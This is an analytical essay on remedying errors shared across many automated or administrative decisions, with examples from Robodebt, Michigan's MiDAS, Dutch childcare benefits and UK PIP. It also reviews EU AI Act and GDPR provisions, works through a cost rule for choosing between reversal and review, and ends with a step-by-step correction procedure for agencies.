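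The software kept working as it always had, but its output became wrong when someone changed the document it was supposed to follow. The Financial Markets Authority said customers had no practical way to check the fees. Australia's payment software similarly became unlawful when Parliament changed "must" to "may".

A duty to look for such errors is effective only if the checks can find them. ASIC's *Offsets, out of mind* (2026) examined eight Australian banks that offer offset accounts, in which a customer's savings reduce the interest on a home loan. If the bank fails to link the account to the loan, the repayments look the same but more of each one goes to interest. Banks paid more than A$55 million in compensation for failures they reported over two years. Staff errors, rather than software faults, caused 86% of the failures that the eight banks identified in ASIC's review, but these were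 just as hard for customers to see.

The eight banks had not detected 77% of those failures until ASIC asked for data, although one bank accounted for most of them. Another bank had not looked at its main error report for almost five years. A third knew from an internal review that its process had serious gaps, but did not try to find the affected customers until ASIC became involved. That bank is now paying more than A$1.4 million and checking loans back to 2019. The Nightly's *Banks behaving badly* reports that one lender told ASIC it did not routinely pay customers unless they complained. The banks' trade association replied that the banks managed more than 99% of offset accounts correctly. ASIC doubts that the low number of reported failures reflects their true extent, because it conflicts with other evidence, including the many customer complaints and the banks' own remediation programmes.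 The full impact is also hard to estimate because some banks could not easily tell who had asked for an account.

### The EU's AI Act and 5,000 wrong refusals

Suppose a bank in the European Union buys a credit-scoring model that treats income from a second job as zero. A rejected applicant complains and wins. The bank then discovers that it rejected 5,000 other people for the same reason. Does European law require the bank to reopen those decisions?

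The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or if public authorities use them to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. If a provider (here, the company that supplied the model) has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to tell the organisations using it. These duties all concern the product. The bank would learn about the fault and could stop refusing people wrongly, but Article 20 does not require anyone to revisit the 5,000 refusals.

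Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the fault had mainly excluded women with two part-time jobs, it might well count as discrimination and so qualify, while an ordinary mistake about income might not. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. A regulator could perhaps argue that corrective action should extend to past decisions, but the article does not explicitly require this or require the provider to notify the people affected.

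Article 86 lets anyone significantly affected by a decision ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Each of the 5,000 would have to ask. An applicant who learns that the model counted only one salary has a good basis for a complaint, but the article does not require the bank to change its decision.

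The Act's record-keeping rules are also a weak basis for a look-back. Public bodies and most other users of a high-risk system must keep its automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law instead. Michigan ran MiDAS for almost two years before switching off its automatic fraud findings, so a benefits agency that kept logs for only six months could have lost most of the evidence by then.

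### When the AI Act's duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the main high-risk requirements, including Article 20, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits. Articles 73 and 86 are in a part of the Act that the postponement does not mention. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the provision that defines those systems is among those being postponed, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

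Systems already in use by then will generally come under the high-risk requirements only if their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Many of the systems in earlier sections would probably never be covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which describes MiDAS and the Robodebt calculation fairly well.

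Applicants get rights sooner under a separate consumer credit law, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess someone's creditworthiness, that person can demand an explanation from a human and a review of the decision. This reopens a refusal only for the person who asks.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to simple software as well as AI. Its accuracy principle requires the bank to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, whether or not anyone has asked. If a faulty payroll feed had left the wrong income on 5,001 files, the bank could not correct one and knowingly leave the rest. It would also have to pass the corrections on to anyone it had given the data to, such as a credit reference agency, unless this proved impossible or involved disproportionate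 effort.

Correcting a file is different from making a new decision. The record that the bank refused someone in March remains accurate even if the refusal was wrong. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in 2017 in a case about an Irish accountancy exam. It held that a candidate's answers are personal data, but that the right to correct data does not let the candidate replace wrong answers afterwards, because the script accurately records what they wrote. In the bank's case, the file may have contained both salaries and only the model ignored one, so there might be no income figure to correct. Lawyers could still argue that the credit score was inaccurate, but that argument is less certain than the one about a wrong salary.

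Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling makes it harder for an operator to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign the decision letter, but each person affected must still contest their own refusal.

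The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. The new version permits automated decisions in more circumstances, but people keep the right to contest them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the EU version, without adding a duty to review earlier decisions.

Regulators can act for people who have not complained. During the pandemic, a Budapest district council obtained residents' data to work out who qualified for financial aid, without properly informing them. Hungary's data protection authority ordered the council to delete the data of people who had never applied. The council objected that none of them had requested deletion, but in 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the authority's power to order it on its own initiative. A regulator could use the same reasoning to make the bank correct data in all 5,000 files. It is less clear whether the regulator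 could also make the bank reconsider the loans.

Organisations can also act for a group. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, people can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue for them, and countries may allow such bodies to act without authorisation. A 2020 directive on representative actions lets approved consumer organisations seek compensation from businesses that break certain EU laws, including the GDPR. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in, a requirement that would probably exclude people who don't know about the error. The applicants would also need to show actual harm, such as a higher interest rate from another lender. The directive covers businesses, so it would help less against a benefits agency.

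The bank must therefore correct wrong data about all 5,000 people, but no provision clearly requires it to reconsider all 5,000 refusals. An authority or court would have to derive that duty from more general ones.

### Time limits and final decisions

People with a right to redress may still be too late to use it. In the UK, customers normally have six years from the event to take a complaint about a financial firm to the ombudsman, or three years from when they should have realised they had reason to complain, if that is later. The second limit is much better suited to hidden errors. One firm described by the FCA planned to exclude customers whose losses were more than six years old, until its board pointed out that they might not have known about the problem. Michigan's six-month filing deadline, by contrast, ran from the first seizure of property and shut out people who had not yet heard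 of the fraud finding.

Legal deadlines limit what people can demand but do not usually stop a firm from paying voluntarily, so a look-back can cover older cases than a lawsuit can. However, old records may be gone, sometimes because privacy law required the operator to delete them.

Decisions by public bodies raise a further problem, because they normally become final if nobody appeals in time. The Court of Justice considered this in 2004 in a case brought by Kühne & Heitz, a Dutch poultry exporter. It had repaid export subsidies after losing in a Dutch court, and a later EU ruling on the same customs rules showed that it should have won. The Court held that the authority had to look at the matter again if four conditions were met:

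1. National law gave the authority the power to reopen the decision.
2. The decision had become final because a court of last resort upheld it.
3. That court had misread EU law without first asking the Court of Justice for a ruling.
4. The company complained as soon as it learned of the later judgment.

The second condition excludes everyone who did not appeal. Two German telecoms companies, i-21 and Arcor, had paid licence fees and let the deadline for a challenge pass, while other companies appealed in time and won. In 2006 the Court of Justice agreed that the fees broke EU law, but held that the 2004 ruling did not help companies that had never used their right of appeal. German law did allow authorities to withdraw a final decision if keeping it would be "downright intolerable", and the Court held that the German court had to apply that test to breaches of EU law as well as national law.

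This protects people only against extreme unfairness. A bank's refusal to lend is not an official decision that becomes final, so a refused borrower does not have to get a final decision reopened. But a person who received a wrong benefits decision generally depends on the agency's willingness to reopen it. Australia's new tribunal must report systemic issues, but this also leaves the agency to decide what to do about closed cases.

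### The UK rule on arrears after a test case

British benefits law is unusually explicit about people who did not appeal. When the Upper Tribunal or a higher court decides in one claimant's case that the government has misread the law, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 requires officials to apply the ruling to other claimants from its date onwards. For any earlier period, officials must decide those claimants' cases as if the government's reading had been correct.

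For example, officials have underpaid two people with the same disability by £30 a week each since 28 November 2014. One of them appeals, wins a test case on 28 November 2016, and receives about £3,120 for the two years. The other receives the right amount from the date of the ruling, but nothing for the two years before it.

Many software faults fall outside this rule. If officials made a mistake to which nobody outside the department contributed, they can generally correct it at any time and pay full arrears. A program that adds up someone's income wrongly would normally qualify. But a legal mistake that only a later ruling has brought to light does not. If programmers correctly code the department's reading of a regulation and a tribunal then rejects that reading, section 27 applies to everyone except those whose cases led to the ruling and certain others whose cases officials had put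 on hold until the ruling.

The department may owe full arrears if it notices its own legal mistake before any tribunal does, but it owes much less if it waits until it loses. If 100,000 people are each underpaid by £30 a week, a ruling that comes a year later saves the department £156 million. The rule therefore gives officials a reason to delay cases, though this doesn't show that they delay them for that reason.

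### The review of disability benefit awards

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in the UK with the extra costs of a disability. Health professionals assessed claimants, and staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), rather than software, decided awards by giving points for each claimant's difficulties. The cases are still useful because a wrong reading of the law affected decisions just as a faulty rule in a program would.

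The Upper Tribunal corrected two of the DWP's readings of the rules. On 28 November 2016 it held that people who could not follow a journey because of overwhelming psychological distress could qualify for more points than the DWP had been giving them. On 9 March 2017 it ruled on how to assess whether people can do something safely, for example when someone might have a seizure while cooking. The DWP had asked only whether harm was more likely than not, and the tribunal said officials also had to consider how serious the harm would be.

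The government responded to the first ruling by changing the regulations in March 2017 so that distress would no longer count in this way. It estimated that the ruling would otherwise add billions of pounds to spending over the following years. That December the High Court struck down the change because it discriminated against people with mental health conditions. In January 2018 ministers decided not to appeal. They announced that the DWP would check all PIP claims, about 1.6 million, and write to anyone who was owed money. Claimants did not have to apply or attend a new assessment.

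Ministers expected up to 220,000 people to gain, or about 14% of those checked. The DWP's progress reports up to 2020 recorded only thousands of payments. The estimate may have been far too high, or staff may have missed people whose old files said little about anxiety or safety. Payment counts cannot distinguish between these explanations, but rechecking a random sample of the unsuccessful cases, with new evidence from the claimants, would have helped to do so.

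Section 27 also limited what people received. The review looked for people who had never complained, but the DWP paid them arrears only from the date of the relevant ruling, even if it had been misreading the law and awarding them too little since 2014.

### Arguments for finality

The usual defence of these limits is that decisions must become final at some point. Governments set budgets and banks set prices on the assumption that old cases are closed. The FCA promises lenders "certainty and finality" from its motor finance scheme, which it hopes will keep car loans available at competitive prices. If every new court ruling reopened decades of decisions, an agency might have to take staff away from people waiting for a first decision.

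These are good reasons to limit the cost of a correction, but not necessarily to leave out people who didn't appeal. Robodebt cost the government far more to unwind than it would have cost to stop in 2017. An operator can also check a sample of cases and then budget for a look-back. If money is short, it could pay everyone part of their loss, or pay the largest losses first, instead of giving the whole amount to those who happened to appeal.

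A second argument is that a decision made today about events in 2006 may be no more accurate than the original, because payslips disappear, officials retire and memories fade. This is convincing for many income apportionment debts, but much less so when the operator still has the inputs and only needs to run the calculation again, as HMRC did for pensioners. It also seems unfair to let an operator rely on the absence of records it should have kept. ASIC's rule gives the customer the benefit of the doubt, which puts the burden on the party that could have prevented the problem.

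Defenders of finality also point out that the law was sometimes uncertain. Officials who followed a reasonable interpretation were not careless, and a court might later change its mind again, as the Australian courts did on the question of when income counts. This is probably the best argument for section 27. But a claimant underpaid because of a reasonable mistake is still short of money, and the test-case winner receives full arrears however reasonable the mistake was. An agency could wait for the final appeal and then pay everyone for the same period.

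The view that people who care about a decision should appeal in time is reasonable for someone who receives a clear letter, understands the reason and can see that it is wrong, but not for someone who can't see a bank's fee calculation or whose fraud notice went to an online account they had stopped using.

The most important argument for finality is that it also protects individuals. A shared error usually benefits some people, who may have spent the money years ago. If an operator could freely reopen every decision, it could demand repayment from them. The law can prevent this by letting the operator correct old decisions in a person's favour but not to their disadvantage, as ministers promised claimants in the PIP review.

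## Remedy designs compared

Once an operator knows whom an error affected and has the legal power to correct it, it still has to choose a remedy. There are five main designs:

- In automatic reversal with recalculation, software works out what each decision should have been and the operator pays the difference. HMRC plans to do this for pensioners. It only works if the operator has reliable inputs.
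- Categorical reversal, as with Robodebt's averaged debts, only requires the operator to know who belongs to the class.
- Individual re-review, as in Michigan, needs evidence, trained staff and time.
- A flat payment gives everyone who qualifies the same sum, or one of a few fixed sums.
- An application-based scheme pays only people who come forward.

Operators can combine these designs, because an application determines whose case staff consider, a review determines whether the decision was wrong, and a flat payment determines how much the person gets. The Dutch childcare benefits operation used all three. A report published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, concludes that this combination was unplanned. The government expected about 20,000 parents, and as applications rose to 70,000, it kept promising more speed and adding schemes. The report also criticises the operation for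 confusing whether someone is a victim with how much they should receive, two questions that compensation law normally keeps separate.

### Ten remedies side by side

The times below run from the first clear warning, or from the order to act, to the main remedy.

| Case | Trigger | Who had to act | Share reached | Time taken | Left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | Court cases the government could not defend | Nobody | Everyone identified; 381,000 people got refunds | About 3 years | Distress, until later class actions; many debts from before July 2015 |
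| Income apportionment payments | Senate questions and tribunal rulings | Each person | Not published | Over 5 years | Underpaid people, convictions, debts from before September 2003 |
| Michigan fraud review | Staff complaints, then federal pressure | Nobody | All 62,784 unappealed findings | 2 years | Lost homes, bankruptcies, damaged credit |
| Michigan class settlement | Lawsuit | Each person | 39% of those eligible | Over 8 years | People whose first seizure came before 9 March 2015 |
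| Dutch childcare benefits | Official inquiries | Each parent | 43,753 recognised; number who never applied unknown | Almost 9 years to finish most assessments | Most claims for further loss |
| Horizon convictions | Group lawsuit, then a television drama | Nobody, to clear a conviction | About 690 people cleared | Almost 4½ years | People who had lost appeals; convictions linked to other software |
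| Medicaid renewals | Federal investigation | Nobody | About 420,000, everyone identified | Under 5 months | Missed treatment; earlier removals |
| UK Child Benefit | Parents' calls, press and MPs | About 9,000 of 14,400 eligible parents | 93% of eligible parents by year's end | About 10 weeks | Most losses beyond the missed payments |
| UK pensioners' tax | Press and MPs | Nobody, for years since 2020–21 | 3.2 million people promised refunds | About 19 months, if HMRC meets its target | Most overcharges from 2010 to 2020 |
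| Meta's police cartoon | Oversight Board | Nobody | All remaining removals | Over a month | The time the posts were offline |

Someone outside the operator helped start each of these corrections. In the Australian, Michigan, Dutch, Post Office and Meta cases, people had already won individual challenges, but their wins did not make the operator correct its decisions about everyone else.

The remedy accounts for only part of the time taken. The Horizon Act cleared people on the day it took effect, and the Robodebt refunds came within about a year of the government's concession in court. Most of the delay in both cases came before anyone had agreed to a remedy. But the Dutch government promised compensation in December 2020 and needed another five years for the assessments, so a simpler design could have saved a great deal of time.

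The table makes automatic remedies look better than they are, because "everyone identified" leaves out anyone the operator's search missed. Operators also tend to choose automatic reversal when their records are good and the error is simple, and those cases would be easier under any design. The Michigan settlement is better evidence that applications exclude people, because 61% of those eligible did not claim even though the state had a list of them.

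### When reversal costs less than review

Suppose an operator has 10,000 suspect decisions, and a random sample suggests that 85% are wrong. Each wrong decision cost someone $500, and reviewing a decision costs $150. If the operator reverses them all, it gives $750,000 to the 1,500 people whose decisions were right. Reviewing every decision first would avoid those mistaken payments but cost $1.5 million.

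The third row below shows an application-based scheme at Michigan's 39% claim rate, assuming that only wronged people apply and staff review each application.

| Design | Paid to wronged people | Paid to others | Cost of reviews | Wronged people left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse every decision | $4.25 million | $0.75 million | None | 0 |
| Review every decision | $4.25 million | None | $1.5 million | 0 |
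| Review applications only | $1.66 million | None | $0.5 million | 5,185 |

The application-based scheme costs the operator the least, but only because the operator keeps almost $2.6 million that belongs to 5,185 of the 8,500 wronged people. The scheme saves nothing overall compared with reversing every decision, since the people who don't claim bear the cost.

The other two designs pay the wronged people the same amount, so the choice between them depends on the remaining costs. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *p* the share of decisions that were correct and *s* the sum at stake in each. For *n* decisions, reversing all of them gives away *n* × *p* × *s*, and reviewing all of them costs *n* × *c*. Reversal without review is therefore cheaper when

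*c* > *p* × *s*

Here *p* × *s* is 0.15 × $500, or $75, which is half the cost of a review. At these costs, reversal is cheaper than review as long as fewer than 30% of the decisions were correct.

The operator can also apply the rule to parts of the class. If a review costs $150 and 15% of decisions are correct at every dollar amount, the operator should reverse those worth less than $1,000 and review the larger ones. It should also treat groups with different error rates separately. Michigan's review upheld 56% of the fraud findings that staff had handled and 15% of the computer-only findings. With $500 at stake in each case, reversing without review would give away an average of $280 per staff-handled case and $75 per computer-only case, so only the staff-handled findings would be worth reviewing.

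The sum at stake should be what the operator would give up. Cancelling a $17,200 penalty costs the operator very little if the person could never have paid it.

The operator needs only a rough value for *p*. Rechecking 400 randomly chosen decisions would cost $60,000 and yield an estimate that 85% are wrong, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Even the low end of that range is well above the 70% at which reversal becomes cheaper.

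### Partly wrong decisions and flat payments

Many decisions are only partly wrong. Chaplin, for instance, really owed A$806.16 of his apportionment debt, so cancelling the whole debt would have given him that much more than the error had cost him. In such cases, the average amount people would receive beyond their actual loss should replace *p* × *s*.

High review costs can justify paying without a review, but they do not by themselves justify leaving a wrong decision in place. Austaxpolicy reports that the Australian government validated its apportionment debts partly to avoid the expense of recalculating them. The government applied the cost argument in debtors' favour when it raised the threshold for waiving small debts. According to The Point (2025), it said that collecting these debts often costs more than they are worth. In *Delivering a Fairer, More Efficient Social Security System*,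 ministers Gallagher and Plibersek (2025) expected the change to remove almost half of the country's backlog of social security debts.

A flat payment can also save the cost of reviews, but the amount matters. Suppose all 10,000 people were wronged, and half lost $100 each while the other half lost $900 each. Paying everyone $500 costs $5 million, equal to their total loss, but underpays half of them by $400. To prevent this, the operator might let people either keep the $500 or ask for a calculation. The people who lost $900 will ask, and the total rises to $7.75 million, including $150 for each review. Calculating every loss from the start would cost only $6.5 million.

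A smaller flat payment of $200, which people could still exchange for a full calculation, would cost $6.25 million. It saves money because overpaying each person with a small loss by $100 costs less than the $150 review it replaces. A flat payment with this option should therefore be close to the typical small loss, which the Dutch payment of €30,000 far exceeded.

An operator could instead make people choose between a flat payment and an assessment, as the Post Office schemes do. That requires fewer reviews, but someone who needs money quickly may accept too little. People should be able to see an estimate of their loss and get free advice before they choose.

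### What the cost rule omits

The rule treats a payment made today as equal to one made in three years. When Commonwealth Ombudsman Anderson examined the paused apportionment reviews in 2023, they had been open for an average of 427 days, against a target of 49. If a year's wait harms each person in the example by even $50, reviewing all 10,000 cases costs $2 million once that harm is included.

The rule also leaves out distress, which a review can prolong or relieve. Being accused of fraud may be much worse than losing $500, and a slow review leaves the person under suspicion for longer. But some people want an official to listen to them and explain what happened. Dutch parents gave their full assessments an average mark of 7.1 out of 10, according to the Tweede Kamer. They were less satisfied with the procedure for objecting to the result, which 41% gave a failing mark. An operator could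 pay first and offer a conversation afterwards to anyone who wants one.

Paying without checks seems unlikely to encourage fraud when the operator selects people from records made before it announced the remedy, because nobody can become eligible by making a false claim. The risk is greater in an open scheme with a large flat payment. Promising to reverse all future errors of the same kind could also tempt people to misreport, so the operator should present the reversal as a response to one past fault.

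Some losses are much larger than the sum taken. The foundation SGH, which assesses Dutch parents' claims for further loss, had arranged more than 1,700 settlements by March 2026, averaging over €76,000. That is nearly twice the average paid after the main assessment, although people with large losses may have been more likely to claim. According to MIRS, the average award in Michigan was $4,131 for hardship and $1,923 for money the agency had seized. People need to apply for compensation for losses like these, but the operator can refund the original sum automatically in the meantime.

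Finally, the rule assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Psyche cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tended to produce more errors. That research concerned predictions, and staff who re-examine a file with new evidence may do better. But if reviewers in the example uphold one in ten of the wrong decisions, 850 people will remain unpaid after the operator has spent $1.5 million.

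### Paying people who lost nothing

Critics object that automatic reversal rewards people who don't deserve it. In the example, 1,500 people get $500 each even though the original decisions about them were right. Identifying these people would cost twice as much as paying them, but taxpayers may still resent the payments. A dispute over undeserving recipients can also harm the real victims, as the argument over the Dutch parents did.

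A better reply is that a discredited method cannot establish that anyone owes a debt or committed fraud. Some people in the class may well owe money or have committed fraud, but the operator has to prove it another way, and usually it has not. This reply is weaker for benefits, where claimants normally have to show that they qualify. If software wrongly refused a group of people, most of whom were ineligible for another reason, the operator should recalculate or review their cases instead of paying them all.

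The operator can limit undeserved payments by defining the class narrowly, by the cause of the error. It can also hold back cases with strong independent evidence of wrongdoing, such as a bank record showing that someone hid their wages. It should be cautious about confessions, because Jo Hamilton and others pleaded guilty under pressure over shortfalls they could not explain. The Australian small-debt waiver excludes fraud and serious rule-breaking, which is reasonable if the finding of fraud does not depend on the faulty calculation.

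### Recalculations that leave people worse off

A correct calculation may show that someone owes more than the operator originally said. Anderson warned that sampling the apportionment debts could uncover new overpayments, which Australian law would require the agency to recover. He suggested waiving them, since the recipients had followed the income-reporting rules and the agency had made the mistake.

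An operator should therefore change past decisions only in the person's favour. It can pay the correct amount in future, with enough notice for anyone whose benefit will fall. It also needs a rule for errors that help and harm the same person. Suppose a recalculation gives someone $75 more for one fortnight and $50 less for the next. Correcting only the first would pay them $75, while correcting both would pay $25. The smaller amount seems fair if the same fault caused both errors, as long as the combined correction can never create a new debt.

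A refund can also make someone worse off if it counts as income and reduces their other benefits. The operator should arrange an exemption before paying anyone.

### Faults in the correction itself

A correction can contain a shared error too, as the FCA's car loan compensation formula did. To prevent this, someone who did not design the correction should work through a random sample by hand. The operator can then pay a small first batch and wait to see whether anyone complains before paying the rest.

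Human approval of every case can fail to catch errors, because officials may apply the same faulty rule as the software, as officials in Michigan did.

An operator can reduce the harm from mistaken corrections by letting software make changes in people's favour but requiring an official to investigate before making any against them. A mistaken change in someone's favour costs the operator money, whereas one against them could repeat the original harm. People also need a right to appeal the correction, because the amount may be too low or the search for affected people may have missed them. If the operator pays too much by mistake, it should not ask for the money back unless the person lied to get it.

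### People who do not want contact

An official letter about an old debt or conviction distresses some people, and it could reveal something they have never told their family. Others may not trust an organisation that once accused them. Dagblad010 reports concern about roughly 1,000 Dutch victims who had registered with SGH but taken no further step, though it is not clear why.

The operator does not need anyone's permission to cancel a debt or correct its records. It can send one short letter that does not mention fraud or the amount, and let recipients choose whether to hear more. It should offer contact through an adviser or charity, and let people refuse the money without losing the correction.

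Payments sometimes require contact. The Dutch recovery organisation missed the legal deadline for paying about 3% of its penalties for late decisions, either because it had no current bank details and could not reach the parent or because a foreign account slowed the payment. In March 2026, it also could not reach 213 parents to complete their assessments, despite several phone calls and letters. An operator should keep the money available for such people, with no deadline or a very long one, so that it does not benefit from failing to find them.

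### When to suspend the system

A faulty system keeps adding victims while the operator plans a remedy. Carney notes that Robodebt could raise about 20,000 debts in a week. At that rate, a ten-week wait for legal advice would add another 200,000.

The operator should suspend the affected type of decision when an upheld appeal points to a fault that does not depend on one person's circumstances, the fault is still affecting decisions, and those decisions take away money, services or liberty. The operator does not need final proof that the decisions were unlawful. For example, wrongly pausing debt collection for a month usually does much less harm than wrongly continuing it.

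A suspension should stop only the harmful decisions. A benefits agency must keep paying people while it stops raising debts or cutting off claims. If a pause would be dangerous, as when software removes violent propaganda, staff can check each decision instead. Staff can also take over when the software is hard to change, as they did in New York's Medicaid programme. The UK government, by contrast, refused to rebuild Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people, because of the cost, even though the system's treatment of some pay dates caused large swings in people's benefits, as Carney reports.

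The agency also has to stop collection without waiting for people to ask. One person told Anderson's office that the agency demanded repayment every three months during a two-year review, and that they had to phone each time to renew the pause. Another lost a tax refund while a pause was supposed to be in force. Michigan Public reported that during the pandemic, Michigan's agency took money from people's benefits without reviewing their cases, which the state attributed to the unprecedented volume of claims and appeals. An agency with too many appeals to handle has a good reason to stop collecting the disputed debts until it catches up.

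### A procedure for operators

The following procedure would suit a benefits agency, and a company could adapt it. It depends on an error lead, a senior official who reports directly to the head of the agency and does not run the system. The deadlines are suggestions and should be shorter when people are losing their only income.

1. The appeal reviewer corrects the person's decision and records the cause. If the same cause could affect anyone else, the reviewer sends the case to the error lead that day.
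2. The error lead decides within five working days whether the error is likely to be shared. Technical staff remove the suspected fault, rerun several hundred recent decisions and report how many change. The lead also checks for similar appeals and complaints.
3. The error lead suspends the affected decisions, and all collection based on them, as soon as the three conditions above are met. This can happen before the checks in step 2 are complete. Only the head of the agency can restart the system, after it has passed tests on cases with known answers.
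4. The chief lawyer advises within 20 working days on whether the decisions were lawful and what powers the agency has to correct them. If the agency disagrees with a tribunal's ruling, the head decides whether to appeal, and the suspension continues in the meantime.
5. The head of data stops any deletion of relevant records and searches for everyone affected. Staff recheck a random sample to estimate the share of wrong decisions and the typical loss, including among people who never complained.
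6. The head of the agency chooses the remedy and publishes the reasons. The default is recalculation if the records contain the correct inputs. If they don't, the head uses the cost rule to decide which cases to reverse without review, and reserves applications for losses that the records cannot show. Where the agency cannot reopen a decision, such as one a tribunal has confirmed, the head should use discretionary payments or ask the minister for legislation, two options Anderson recommended considering.
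7. An independent auditor checks a sample of the corrected decisions by hand and decides whether payments can begin.
8. The head of payments sends refunds and cancels debts without waiting for replies. The chief lawyer tells courts, credit agencies and other public bodies which of their records need correcting.
9. An official who had no part in the original decision hears appeals against the correction, with a further appeal to a tribunal. Either can increase the remedy but not reduce it. The official sends any new shared error back to the error lead.
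10. The head publishes results every three months until the auditor agrees that the work is complete. The figures should show how many people the agency found, corrected, paid, refused and could not reach. They should also separate completed reviews from those that people gave up. In December 2021 the number of Dutch parents with a completed assessment seemed to jump from about 5,300 to 8,500, but an MP told the Tweede Kamer that about 3,200 of them had accepted the €30,000 and given up their assessment.
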